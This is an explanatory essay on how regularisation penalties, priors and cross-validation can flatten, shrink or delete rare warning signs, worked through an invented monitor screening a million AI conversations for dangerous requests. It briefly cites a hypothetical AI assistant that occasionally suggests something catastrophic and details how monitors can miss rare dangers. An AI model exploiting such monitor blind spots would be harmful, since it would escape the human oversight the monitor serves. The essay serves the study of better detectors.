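# Do regularised learners underrepresent rare events, and does that hide rare dangers?

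## What is a regularised learner, and what would it mean to underrepresent a rare event?

Regularisation means penalising a model for fitting its data too closely, because a model that learns the accidents of one dataset along with the patterns makes worse predictions for new cases. A regularised learner is any model trained with such a penalty, such as a hospital's risk score or a large language model. The penalty usually pulls estimates toward what is typical, which raises the question of whether it gives rare events too low a probability and lets rare dangers go unnoticed.

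### The worry about average-case training

A model may handle rare events badly even without a regularisation penalty, because developers usually train it to do well on average, and an event that occurs once in 100,000 cases barely changes an average, however disastrous it is. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that such training can fail to control the probability of "tail events", rare outcomes that might do great harm. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that is safe on nearly every project but might, very occasionally, suggest something catastrophic. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the same organisation, adds that rarity in training offers little reassurance, because inputs that were rare then can become common later, especially if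 people search for them.

A rare group has little weight in an average. Larsson (2026), in *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets*, calculates how little for a simple regression with one common yes/no feature and one rare one. Let q be the share of cases that have the rare feature, and suppose the model gets that feature's coefficient wrong (the coefficient sets how far the feature moves the prediction). The squared mistake in the coefficient has weight q(1−q) in the average error over all cases, and weight (1−q)² in the average error over the cases that have the feature. If q is 1 in 10,000, those weights are about 0.0001 and 0.9998.

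Without a penalty, a learner can still fit the rare group correctly given enough data and training, because doing so lowers the average error slightly. The group's tiny weight therefore doesn't create a bias by itself. The stronger claim is that a penalty prevents the learner from fitting the group, because the rare coefficient would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the average error.

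Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) make this claim for language models in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*. They trained fairly small models on film reviews with increasing amounts of weight decay, the usual penalty in neural networks, which pulls every weight toward zero during training. Between no decay and the strongest setting they tabulate, the average training loss (a measure of prediction error) rose from 0.051 to 0.068. A second loss, which gives rare tokens (the words and word fragments a language model handles) the same weight as common ones, rose from 0.066 to 0.163. They say the damage happens "silently" because practitioners watch the average. Both losses were measured on the training text, so they show how well the models fitted rare tokens, not how well they would predict them in fresh text.

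Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) makes an older, theoretical case. It treats data as a mixture of many groups, a few large and a long tail of small ones. In a training set of n examples, some groups appear exactly once. A learner can't tell from one example whether its group makes up roughly 1/n of the population, and will probably appear again, or is so rare that it hardly affects accuracy. To be sure of memorising the first kind, it has to memorise both. So anything that limits memorisation, including a penalty, reduces accuracy, and the loss can fall disproportionately on less frequent groups. In Feldman's numerical example, about 17% of 50,000 samples are the only example from their group, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable. But this analysis, too, measures average error, which doesn't account for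 how much harm a mistake does. By that measure, Feldman finds no significant benefit in memorising groups much rarer than 1/n.

### A million conversations

In an invented example, an AI system holds 1,000,000 conversations, and 100 of them are dangerous. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is therefore 0.01%. A common but weak warning sign might be the mention of a toxic chemical, which nearly always comes up in schoolwork or household chores. A rare but strong one might be a request for help getting round a supplier's identity checks. To keep the arithmetic simple, no conversation shows both signs.

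| Conversations | Number | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strong sign | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Common weak sign | 200,000 | 40 | 0.02% |
| Neither sign | 799,960 | 40 | 0.005% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |

### Fitting a model, with and without a penalty

Logistic regression is the standard model for yes/no outcomes. It starts from a constant, the intercept, and adds a coefficient for each feature that is present. The sum is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the event. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 0.01% has log-odds of −9.2. To reproduce the shares in the table, the model needs an intercept of −9.9 and coefficients of 1.4 for the weak sign and 9.9 for the strong one.

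Maximum likelihood finds the coefficients that make the observed data most probable, with no penalty. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which 5 of 100 people without a risk factor have the event, as does 1 of 5 people with the risk factor. Maximum likelihood predicts the observed shares, 5% and 20%. The average prediction is 5.71%, which equals the overall observed share of 6 events in 105 people. This match holds for maximum likelihood generally, as long as the model has an intercept.

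Penalties are useful because maximum likelihood can produce extreme estimates from small samples. In *Regression and Other Stories*, Gelman, Hill and Vehtari (2020) fit voting models to American pre-election surveys. The 1964 survey included 87 African Americans, and none of them reported a preference for the Republican, Barry Goldwater. The maximum likelihood coefficient is therefore minus infinity, which implies that no African American anywhere would vote Republican. A mild prior (a statement, made before seeing the data, of which values are plausible) makes the coefficient finite and barely changes the estimates for other election years.

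A penalty does a similar job. It is a term in the training objective that makes the objective worse as coefficients grow. PREMA's *Likelihood penalization*, from an Austrian and Slovenian project on predicting rare events, gives the two common forms. Ridge regression subtracts λ times the sum of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood, and the lasso subtracts λ times the sum of their absolute values, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out data best on average. Because rare events contribute little to that average, they have little influence on the choice of λ, just as they have little influence on training.

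With λ = 1 and features coded as 0 and 1, the coefficients 1.4 and 9.9 give a ridge penalty of about 2 + 98. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the coefficient on the strong sign, and only 40 conversations in a million provide evidence for it. The result is shrinkage, which means that an estimate moves toward a fixed target because of a penalty or a prior.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, show how this depends on rarity in ordinary linear regression. If the features are uncorrelated and the data free of noise, ridge keeps a fraction

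n·q(1−q) / (n·q(1−q) + λ)

of a yes/no feature's true coefficient. Take 1,000 cases and λ = 10. A feature present in half the cases keeps 96% of its coefficient, and a feature present in ten of them keeps 50%. That looks like the stronger claim in one line of algebra, but there is an escape. Divide each feature by its standard deviation before fitting, as many analysts do by routine, and the fraction becomes n/(n + λ), or 99% for both. The price is a noisier estimate of the rare coefficient. In the million conversations the same rescaling turns the bill upside down, and the weak sign then incurs nearly eighty times the penalty of the strong one. Whether a penalty singles out rare features can hang on a preprocessing step that few people think of as a modelling decision.

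### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the cases it gives a 5% probability turn out to be events. Ranking is how well the model's scores place events above non-events, whatever the size of the scores. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. A model that ranks at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks perfectly has an AUC of 1. A model that reproduces the shares in the table has an AUC of 0.72.

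A model can rank cases well even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would not change its AUC, which measures only ranking. But every patient's predicted risk would then fall below the threshold at which surgeons choose the more extensive operation.

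That level is a threshold, the score above which a detector raises an alarm or a doctor acts. For the ovarian model, clinicians often use 10%, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each extensive operation that a patient needed. Small calibration errors matter a good deal at a threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart disease risk with nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selects 110 men per 1,000 for treatment, while the other, which overestimates risk, selects 206.

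Recall is the share of dangerous cases that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. In the million conversations, a detector with a threshold of 10% flags only the 40 with the strong sign, which gives a recall of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.002%. Lowering the threshold to 0.015% makes it flag those with the weak sign too. This raises recall to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 20%, so somebody has to read about 200,000 harmless conversations.

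### Three meanings of "underrepresent"

People can mean quite different things when they say that a model underrepresents rare events, and much of the disagreement about the claim comes from not specifying which one they mean.

One meaning is that the estimated probabilities are too low on average. For example, the probabilities for the million conversations might add up to 60 when 100 are dangerous. Insurers worry about this because premiums have to cover claims. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, want premiums and claims to match across the whole portfolio and also within meaningful groups of policyholders. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the predictions of boosted trees and neural networks generally add up to well below total claims,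 even on their own training data.

An explicit penalty is not necessarily the cause of underrepresentation. Ridge logistic regression usually leaves the intercept unpenalised, so the average prediction still equals the observed share, as Puhr and colleagues note. Other parts of training can also cause underrepresentation. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, traces a shortfall in rare tokens to Adam and similar optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights. Stopping a network's training early, a common substitute for a penalty, also biases the average, according to *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026), a work on forecasting insurance claims. That work corrects the bias by multiplying every prediction by one number. If the true total is known, a low average is the easiest of these faults to find and fix.

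When risks are flattened, the average prediction is right, but predictions for the truly risky cases are too close to the base rate. Suppose the 40 conversations with the strong sign are each given a 5% risk when they should get 50%. The predicted number of dangerous conversations among them is then 2 instead of 20. If the missing 18 are spread evenly over the other 999,960 conversations, each one's predicted risk rises by less than 0.002 of a percentage point. The total is still 100, so checking it would not reveal the error. But anyone making a decision about one of those 40 conversations would be badly misled, and a detector with a 10% threshold would flag nothing.

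However, the scores are still in the same order, so a detector that sends the 40 highest-scoring conversations to a human reviewer catches the same 20 dangerous ones, and the AUC is still 0.72. Stretching the scores back out reverses the other changes.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer–Lemeshow test*, reports a ridge model for diagnosing glaucoma, using real data with 62 measurements from each of 196 eyes. The model ranks the eyes well, with an AUC of 0.905, but its calibration slope is 2.43. A slope of 1 means the risks are spread correctly, and a higher slope means they are too moderate. Taken at face value, a slope of 2.43 means that a stated risk of 70% should be about 89%. Ebrahim concludes that the risks are "too flat rather than mis-ordered" and that the model needs recalibrating, not rebuilding. Half of the eyes had glaucoma, so flattening doesn't require a rare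 event. It also isn't clearly a mistake. In one of his simulations, the penalty that made a correct model fail the standard calibration test also brought its probabilities 28% closer to the truth, on average, than no penalty did.

In the last meaning, the learner lacks a feature that distinguishes the rare event, and adjusting its scores cannot supply that feature. If the monitor cannot detect the strong sign at all, the 40 conversations that carried it look like the 799,960 with no sign, and all 800,000 get the same probability, 0.0075%. That probability is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 800,000 are dangerous, and the total is still 100. But the AUC falls to 0.60, and no threshold will pick out the 20 conversations that were once easy to find.

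For a detector, the most worrying form of underrepresentation is the lack of a feature for the rare event. *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (2022) offers some theoretical support: in its model of data with many rare subcategories, a learner succeeds if and only if it identifies the right features. Training for average performance gives a reason to expect missing features. In discussing how one might model a network's internal activity, the Alignment Research Center describes a hypothetical "lethality" feature that would be informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical behaviour, so learning it would barely improve a method's average score. An explicit penalty can also remove a feature, as the lasso does when it sets a coefficient to exactly zero. In the noise-free case that Larsson and Wallin analyse, if features are not rescaled, a rare feature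 is more likely to be removed than a common one with the same true effect.

Neither a check on the total nor an ordinary calibration curve will reveal a missing feature. The check within groups that Denuit and colleagues recommend would expose it if somebody looked at the 40 conversations as a group, but identifying that group requires the feature that the monitor lacks.

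## How does a penalty change the estimated probability of a rare event?

A penalty can make a model underestimate a risk even when the model has exactly the feature it needs. The size of the underestimate depends mainly on how many dangerous examples show the feature, and much less on how reliable the feature is. For ridge logistic regression, the whole effect can be derived from two short equations.

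### What the penalty does to the equations

Let yᵢ be 1 if conversation i is dangerous and 0 if it isn't, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives it. Ridge regression minimises

−Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2) Σ βⱼ²

The first sum is the negative log-likelihood. The second sum includes the coefficients of the warning signs but not the intercept. *To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) uses the same form of penalty. The factor of one half is there to simplify the derivative, but it also makes the penalty at λ = 1 half as strong as in the earlier sum of 2 + 98.

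If the log-odds of one conversation rise slightly, its term in the first sum changes at the rate pᵢ − yᵢ. Raising the intercept raises the log-odds of every conversation equally and leaves the penalty unchanged, so at the minimum the differences pᵢ − yᵢ must add up to zero. The predicted number of dangerous conversations then equals the observed number, so ridge regression keeps the average prediction at the base rate, at least on its training data. However, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a standard Python tool, has one optional solver that also penalises the intercept, which pulls the average prediction toward one half.

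Raising a sign's coefficient affects only the conversations that show the sign. Say there are n₁ of them, y₁ are dangerous, and their average predicted probability is p₁. At the minimum,

y₁ − n₁p₁ = λβ

The left side is the number of dangerous conversations with the sign, minus the number the model predicts among all conversations with the sign. These numbers are equal without a penalty, but a penalty makes the prediction too low by λβ. Because the model's predicted total must still match the actual total, it overestimates the risk in conversations without the sign.

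Since n₁p₁ is always positive, β must be less than y₁/λ. A coefficient of β multiplies the odds by e^β, so after k dangerous examples a sign can't multiply the odds by more than e^(k/λ). With λ = 1, that limit is 2.7 for one example, 7.4 for two and 148 for five. The limit is the same even if every conversation with the sign was dangerous. In the million conversations, such a sign would need nine examples before the estimated probability of danger passed 10%, and about twenty before it passed 50%. Scikit-learn's default ridge penalty corresponds to λ = 1 here.

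### The million conversations with a penalty

Solving the equations for the earlier table, with λ = 1, gives these risks:

| Conversations | Dangerous | No penalty | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strong sign | 20 of 40 | 50% | 28% |
| Common weak sign | 40 of 200,000 | 0.020% | 0.019% |
| Neither sign | 40 of 799,960 | 0.0050% | 0.0062% |

The model now predicts 11.3 dangerous conversations with the strong sign instead of 20. It predicts 9.8 more among conversations with no sign, 8.7 of them shifted from the strong sign and 1.1 from the weak sign.

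But twenty examples is a lot for a rare danger. Suppose the strong sign is ten times rarer, appearing in 4 conversations, 2 of them dangerous, and the common sign is more informative than before, appearing in 10,000 conversations, 60 of them dangerous. The total is still 100 dangerous conversations in a million.

| Conversations | Dangerous | No penalty | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strong sign | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.03% |
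| Common sign | 60 of 10,000 | 0.60% | 0.55% |
| Neither sign | 38 of 989,996 | 0.0038% | 0.0045% |

The estimate for the strong sign has fallen by a factor of about 1,500 and is now well below the estimate for the common sign. The order of the scores has changed as well as their spread, which is a problem for any alarm that relies on the highest scores. The order changes here because two examples limit the strong sign's coefficient to 2, while the common sign keeps a coefficient of 4.8. It doesn't always change. The weak sign in the original table had a coefficient of only about 1.1 after shrinkage, so a strong sign with two examples would still have scored higher, though its estimated probability would have been less than 0.1%.

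Multiplying every count in the second table by the same number leaves all the observed shares as they were, but it changes the strong sign's estimate enormously:

| Dangerous conversations with the strong sign | No penalty | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.03% |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 27% |
| 200 of 400 | 50% | 47.5% |

β never needs to be much above 10, so the shortfall λβ never exceeds about ten conversations, which is 2.5 percentage points if there are 400 conversations. But if a sign has only two dangerous examples, the shortfall can be nearly two conversations, almost all of the dangerous ones.

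Blagus and Goeman (2020), in *Mean squared error of ridge estimators in logistic regression*, give an approximation that helps explain how an ordinary penalty can reduce 50% to 0.03%. For a group with *a* events in *n* cases, a ridge penalty that shrinks toward a common mean *m* gives an estimate of roughly (*a* + 4λ*m*)/(*n* + 4λ), as if 4λ imaginary cases with the average risk had been added to the group. With λ = 1 and an average risk near zero, two events in four cases would give about 25%, which is still far above 0.03%. However, the approximation is built around a probability of one half and, as Blagus and Goeman point out, works best near that value.

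The penalty acts on log-odds, and a small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1−p) times as much. That factor is 1/4 when p is one half and about 1/10,000 when p is 0.01%. If the approximation starts from the base rate instead, the penalty is worth 10,000 imaginary conversations rather than 4, and the estimate is (2 + 1)/(4 + 10,000), or 0.03%. So the same λ can be mild for an outcome that happens half the time and brutal for a rare one. (This shortcut is good only while the estimate stays near the base rate. For 20 out of 40 it would give 0.2%, far below the exact 27%.)

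These results assume that the signs are coded as 0 and 1 and not rescaled. Dividing each sign by its standard deviation changes the shortfall from λβ to λq(1−q)β, where q is the share of conversations with the sign. For a sign in 4 conversations out of a million, the new shortfall is close to zero. Even if the analyst then makes λ a hundred times larger, to shrink the common sign about as much as before, the strong sign's estimate is 49.9%. The remedy that Larsson and Wallin describe for linear regression therefore works here too, but it means accepting the observed rate of two out of four almost unadjusted.

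Researchers differ in which features they rescale. Šinkovec and colleagues rescale every feature in their simulations. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) rescale numerical features in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, but they keep a gap of 1 between "no" and "yes" for yes/no features, so the limit on examples would apply if they used a ridge penalty.

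### Is two out of four good evidence?

One could object that four conversations are too few to justify a risk estimate of 50%, since an exact 95% confidence interval for two out of four runs from about 7% to 93%. Greenland, Mansournia and Altman (2016), in *Sparse data bias*, warn that maximum likelihood can give seriously biased estimates of effects when data are sparse. Adding cases without the rare feature may not help. Yan and Bien (2018), in *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions*, prove for ordinary linear regression without a penalty that if a feature appears in a fixed number of cases, its estimated coefficient does not converge to the true value, however large the rest of the dataset becomes.

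Shrinkage can give a better estimate in these conditions. Over repeated samples of four conversations, an estimate close to zero has a smaller mean squared error than the observed share if the true risk is below 20%, and a larger one if it is above 20%. Blagus and Goeman prove more generally that, for groups like these, a little shrinkage always reduces the total mean squared error, but any fixed amount is too much for some true probabilities.

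Squared error is a strange standard for rare dangers. It penalises estimating a 10% risk at 0.03% about as much as estimating a 50% risk at 60%, because both estimates are off by about ten percentage points. Somebody screening for catastrophes would care much more about the first error.

If a sign was chosen in advance and two of the four conversations with that sign were dangerous, that is excellent evidence that the risk is not 0.03%. At that risk, the chance of finding at least two dangerous conversations among four would be less than one in a million. Four conversations are still too few to tell whether the risk is 10% or 90%.

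Analysts often don't choose the signs in advance. If they consider a million irrelevant signs, such as unusual words, that each appear in four conversations, about 400 will appear in exactly one dangerous conversation by luck alone. Each of these has an observed risk of 25% and a true risk of 0.01%, so it is right to shrink them almost to the base rate. But the expected number of signs with two dangerous conversations is only 0.06. A second example therefore makes coincidence thousands of times less plausible, yet with λ = 1 it raises the ceiling on the odds multiplier only from 2.7 to 7.4.

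So the shrunken estimate is sensible for most signs with a single dangerous example, if there are many candidates and no other reason to suspect them. It may also be sensible for a sign with two dangerous examples out of four, if the search was much wider. There can be billions of combinations of words, and a coincidence of that size among them is no surprise. The shrunken estimate may also be sensible if the two dangerous conversations came from one person on one afternoon, since they are really one example, or if the labels are often wrong. In other cases, an estimate of 0.03% reflects the penalty far more than the data.

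### The penalty as a prior belief

A penalty is mathematically equivalent to a prior. Gelman (2014) notes that maximising a penalised likelihood gives the posterior mode, the most probable coefficients given the data and the prior. In ridge regression, each coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ.

With λ = 1, this prior implies that 95% of signs multiply or divide the odds by at most 7. To raise the risk from its level with neither sign to 50%, the strong sign has to multiply the odds by about 26,000. That requires a coefficient of 10.2, which is ten standard deviations from the mean and virtually impossible under a normal prior. The estimate of 0.03% therefore follows from combining two dangerous examples with a prior that all but rules out signs this strong.

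This also gives a way to choose λ without looking at the data. Šinkovec and colleagues describe how to convert a plausible range for a feature's effect into a penalty. If an analyst is 95% sure that the feature multiplies the odds by between 1/4 and 4, λ should be 2. For a range of 1/16 to 16, λ should be 1/2.

The plausible range for a coefficient depends on the outcome, however. Gelman and colleagues (2008) base their default prior on the idea that a change of 10 in log-odds is very unlikely, because they rarely see a feature that moves a probability from 1% to 99%. They tested priors on 45 public datasets, in which the outcome occurred in 13% to 79% of cases. That is a reasonable basis for predicting votes or common diseases. But when the starting risk is 1 in 26,000, a change of 10 in log-odds raises it only to about a half, and the purpose of a monitor for rare dangers is to find the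 features that can do that.

Gelman and his colleagues prefer a Cauchy prior to a normal one, partly because its much heavier tails allow for occasional large coefficients. Both priors peak at zero, but the shape of the tails strongly affects how much the penalty shrinks large coefficients. Whatever the penalty, the fitted model's shortfall in predicted dangerous conversations equals the penalty's pull on the coefficient. With ridge, the pull is λβ, so it is greatest for the strongest signs. With the lasso, it is λ for any nonzero coefficient. With a Cauchy prior of scale s, it is 2β/(s² + β²), which approaches zero as the coefficient gets large. Sander Greenland and Mohammad Ali Mansournia, whose proposal Gelman was discussing in 2014, recommend a log-F(1,1) prior, which has a pull of at most half a conversation.

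Here is what each does to the strong sign in the second version of the example, if one or two of its four conversations are dangerous:

| Penalty or prior | 1 of 4 dangerous | 2 of 4 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Lasso, λ = 1 | 0.004% (sign deleted) | 25% |
| log-F(1,1) | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 20% | 45% |

Regularisation methods can treat the same four conversations very differently. Ridge nearly eliminates the sign's estimated effect, while the Cauchy prior barely changes it. Because of its heavy tails, the Cauchy prior would also assign a risk of about 20% to each of the 400 irrelevant signs that appeared in one dangerous conversation by chance. Which error is preferable depends on how many signs are under consideration and how much harm a false alarm does.

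### How the lasso deletes a rare sign

PREMA notes that both ridge and the lasso introduce some bias in the coefficients to reduce the mean squared error. Only the lasso routinely removes a sign altogether. It does so when the observed number of dangerous conversations among those with the sign is within λ of the number the model would predict if it had no coefficient for that sign.

For a very rare sign the predicted number is practically zero (about 0.0002 for the four conversations), so the sign needs more than λ dangerous examples to survive. With λ = 2, the lasso deletes the strong sign, and it would do the same if both of its only two conversations had been dangerous. A sign that clears the bar gets off lightly, because the model subtracts just λ dangerous conversations from its count. With λ = 1, a sign with 20 out of 40 comes out at 47.5%, against 27% with ridge. (The same value of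 λ doesn't mean the same overall strength in the two methods, so this isn't a fair contest between them.)

Deletion is worse than shrinkage in one respect: it creates the missing-feature problem, which recalibration can't fix.

Yan and Bien saw this when they predicted TripAdvisor hotel ratings from the adjectives in each review. More than 95% of the adjectives each appeared in fewer than 5% of the reviews. In a training set of 1,700 reviews and 2,397 adjectives, the rarest word the lasso kept was "filthy", which appeared in 0.47% of reviews, or about eight of them. It kept "heard" and "loud" but dropped "yelled", "shouted", "screaming", "crying", "blaring" and "banging", each of which appeared in between one and seven reviews. The dropped words are very likely related to how well guests slept.

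They pool words with similar meanings, using a tree of similarities built from other text. Pooling adds the words' counts together, which helps because a rare sign has too few examples on its own. Their method gave all six words one shared negative coefficient, and it kept 797 words that appeared in only one review each. It predicted better than the ordinary lasso when data were scarce, but the two did about equally well on average once there were more than about ten reviews for every adjective. This evidence is about ratings rather than rare dangers, but the pooling method would also apply to dangers. If ten signs like the strong one each had two dangerous conversations out of four, and somebody recognised all ten as ways of evading a supplier's checks, the combined sign would have 20 dangerous conversations out of 40.

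Rescaling helps the lasso less than it helps ridge. Larsson and Wallin show that an analyst has to divide a yes/no feature by its variance, not its standard deviation, to stop its rarity from affecting how much the lasso shrinks its coefficient. In one simulation, they gave 20 features the same true effect but different degrees of imbalance. Without rescaling, the lasso consistently gave a coefficient of zero to the most unbalanced feature, which had the same value in all but five of the 500 cases. Dividing by the variance reduces this bias but makes the estimates noisier, and they warn that it could cause problems when features are very unbalanced and the data are noisy.

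### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Most analysts choose λ by cross-validation rather than deriving it from a prior belief. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2024) describes the usual version, in which the analyst splits the data into ten parts and tests each candidate λ on every part, using a model fitted to the other nine.

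If the model had only the two signs, this procedure would detect the strong sign in the second version of the example. Moving from λ = 1 to almost no penalty would reduce the held-out loss by about 14 units (in natural logarithms), out of a total of roughly 800 for the million conversations. Almost all of that reduction would come from the two dangerous conversations with the strong sign.

But a real monitor might have thousands of coefficients, most of them useless, and the same λ applies to all of them. By a standard approximation for large samples, each useless coefficient adds about half a unit to the held-out loss if there is no penalty. About thirty of them are enough to cancel the benefit of getting the strong sign right. Cross-validation will then select a penalty that works well for the useless signs, and the average loss will improve even though the estimate for the strong sign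 falls sharply.

The problem is worse for a sign that appears in only one dangerous conversation. When that conversation is held out, the training data contain no dangerous conversations with the sign, so a lightly penalised model gives the held-out conversation a near-zero probability of being dangerous and incurs a very large loss. The one example that should alert the analyst to the sign therefore pushes cross-validation towards a heavier penalty.

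Šinkovec and colleagues illustrate this with two invented datasets of 100 people each. In both, 9 of the 80 people with a certain feature have the event. Among the 20 people without the feature, nobody has the event in the first dataset and one person does in the second. Cross-validation over values of the penalty strength λ from 0.000001 to 100 selected the smallest value for the first dataset and the largest for the second. In the second dataset, this heavy penalty reduced the feature's coefficient to 0.06, compared with 0.65 under a fixed penalty based on a plausible range of effects.

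Their simulations, with 100 to 500 people and events in 10% or 25% of them, showed the same instability. The chosen λ varied widely from sample to sample, and it tended to be high when the best value was low, and vice versa. Pavlou and colleagues also report that cross-validation often shrinks the coefficients too much. They attribute part of this to the smaller training sets, because a model fitted to 90% of the data needs a somewhat heavier penalty than one fitted to all of it. They correct for this by first resampling the data to make a slightly larger dataset, which improved calibration in their tests. For a rare sign, cross-validation can remove far more than 10% of the evidence, since holding out one of two dangerous examples removes half of it.

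A λ that predicts well on average may still shrink an unusual coefficient too much. In tests by Gelman and colleagues, a Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.75 gave the best average predictions. They still recommend a scale of 2.5, which shrinks coefficients less, because they think a default prior should assume less than the analyst probably knows.

When events or features are rare, Šinkovec and colleagues recommend setting the penalty in advance, from plausible assumptions about the effects. The penalty can differ between features, and a prior can be centred on a value other than zero. If experts already consider requests to evade identity checks very dangerous, the analyst could centre the prior for that feature on a coefficient of 8. With λ still at 1, two dangerous conversations out of four would then give an estimated probability of about 26%.

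## Does a penalty always lower the estimate?

A penalty moves an estimate toward a target, so it lowers the estimate only when the target is below it. The ridge penalty in the last section pulled toward the base rate, so it lowered the estimate for the strong sign but raised the one for conversations with neither sign. Some other methods pull toward one half, which raises the estimate for any rare event. Maximum likelihood, which has no penalty, has a small downward bias for rare events, at least on the log-odds scale, so a penalty that raises the estimate can correct it.

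### The bias of a model with no penalty

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warned political scientists that ordinary logistic regression "can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events". The events they had in mind were wars. In their data on pairs of countries since the Second World War, 1,042 of 303,814 observations (0.34%) were at war. (Much of the paper concerns a different problem, how to correct the intercept when researchers keep every event but only a sample of the non-events.)

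They give a rough formula for the average error in the intercept:

bias ≈ (π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π))

Here n is the number of cases and π is the average probability of the event. If the event is rare, the numerator is close to −0.5 and the denominator is close to nπ, the expected number of events. The bias is therefore about −1/(2 × the number of events), and the number of harmless cases hardly affects it. King and Zeng derived the formula for a model with one feature whose coefficient is known, but it is also the usual approximation for a model with only an intercept.

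For a million conversations, it gives:

| Expected dangerous conversations | Bias in the log-odds | Estimated odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.005 | 0.5% too low |
| 10 | −0.05 | 5% too low |
| 1 | −0.5 | 39% too low |

The last row is only a formal result. If the expected number of dangerous conversations is one, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none, and maximum likelihood then gives log-odds of minus infinity. King and Zeng kept such cases out of their simulations by not combining very rare events with small samples.

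This bias arises because the model works in logarithms; the plain frequency is unbiased. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are dangerous on average. The count in a sample will sometimes be 7 and sometimes 13, which average 10. The logarithms of 7 and 13 are 1.946 and 2.565, which average 2.256, while the logarithm of 10 is 2.303. The shortfall of 0.047 is close to the 0.05 in the table. A logarithm falls further when the count drops by three than it rises when the count goes up by three, so the log-odds are too low on average even though the frequency is right on average. King and Zeng make the general point with a simpler function. The average of a sample is an unbiased estimate of the population average, but one divided by the sample average is a biased estimate of one divided by the population average.

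This warning needs qualifying, because maximum likelihood makes the average prediction equal the observed share of events even when the intercept is wrong. In King and Zeng's simulations with 1,000 cases, about 28 of them events, the intercept was too low and the feature's coefficient was too high. They describe these errors as partly compensating. On the log-odds scale, such a model underestimates the risk of typical cases and exaggerates the risk of cases with high values of the feature. Ridge has the opposite effect on those high-value cases.

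King and Zeng also offer an intuition, which they call heuristic. Suppose events tend to have high scores. If there are only five events, the lowest score among them will almost always be higher than the lowest score an event could have. Thousands of non-events, however, will cover nearly the full range of non-event scores. Anyone who draws a boundary between the two groups will then put it too far toward the events and classify too few cases as dangerous.

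For the data on wars, the formula gives a bias of about −0.0005, which lowers the odds by 0.05%. The bias would be larger in a model with many features, but a thousand events is a lot of information. King and Zeng's most striking figure is a gap of 1.8 percentage points between the risks estimated by ordinary logistic regression and by their preferred method. It comes from simulated datasets of 20,000 cases with about 30 events (0.15%), and it is the largest gap on a grid of feature values reaching five standard deviations from the mean, where almost no real case would lie.

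### Adding half an event

In 1993, David Firth proposed a penalty that removes most of this bias. It uses the Jeffreys prior, which is derived from the model and the data rather than from beliefs about the coefficients. The prior is highest when every predicted probability is one half, so it pulls predictions toward that value.

If the model has a separate estimate for each group of cases, Firth's penalty is the same as adding half an event and half a non-event to every group. Adding a half to a count of k raises its logarithm by about 1/(2k), which cancels the bias of −1/(2k). The counts of 7 and 13 become 7.5 and 13.5, and their logarithms average 2.309, very close to the correct 2.303. But the counts themselves now average 10.5 instead of 10, so the penalty that corrects the log-odds makes the estimated probability of a rare event too high on average.

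Puhr and colleagues show this with an example of 105 people. Firth's penalty raises the estimated risk from 5% (5 in 100) to 5.4% (5.5 in 101) for people without the risk factor, and from 20% (1 in 5) to 25% (1.5 in 6) for people with it. The average prediction rises from 5.71%, the observed rate, to 6.38%, which is 11.6% too high. Statisticians usually class Firth's method as shrinkage, but here it increases the risk factor's estimated effect, from multiplying the odds by 4.75 to multiplying them by 5.8.

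The overstatement grows with the number of features. For N people, k events and p features, Puhr and colleagues give the average prediction as roughly

(k + (p + 1)/2) / (N + p + 1)

With 25 events among 500 people and ten features, this is 30.5/511, or 5.97%, which is 19.4% higher than the observed share of 5%. The paper's simulations of the same situation, with features unrelated to the outcome, also gave an overstatement of 19.4%, the largest for Firth's penalty in any of the 45 settings.

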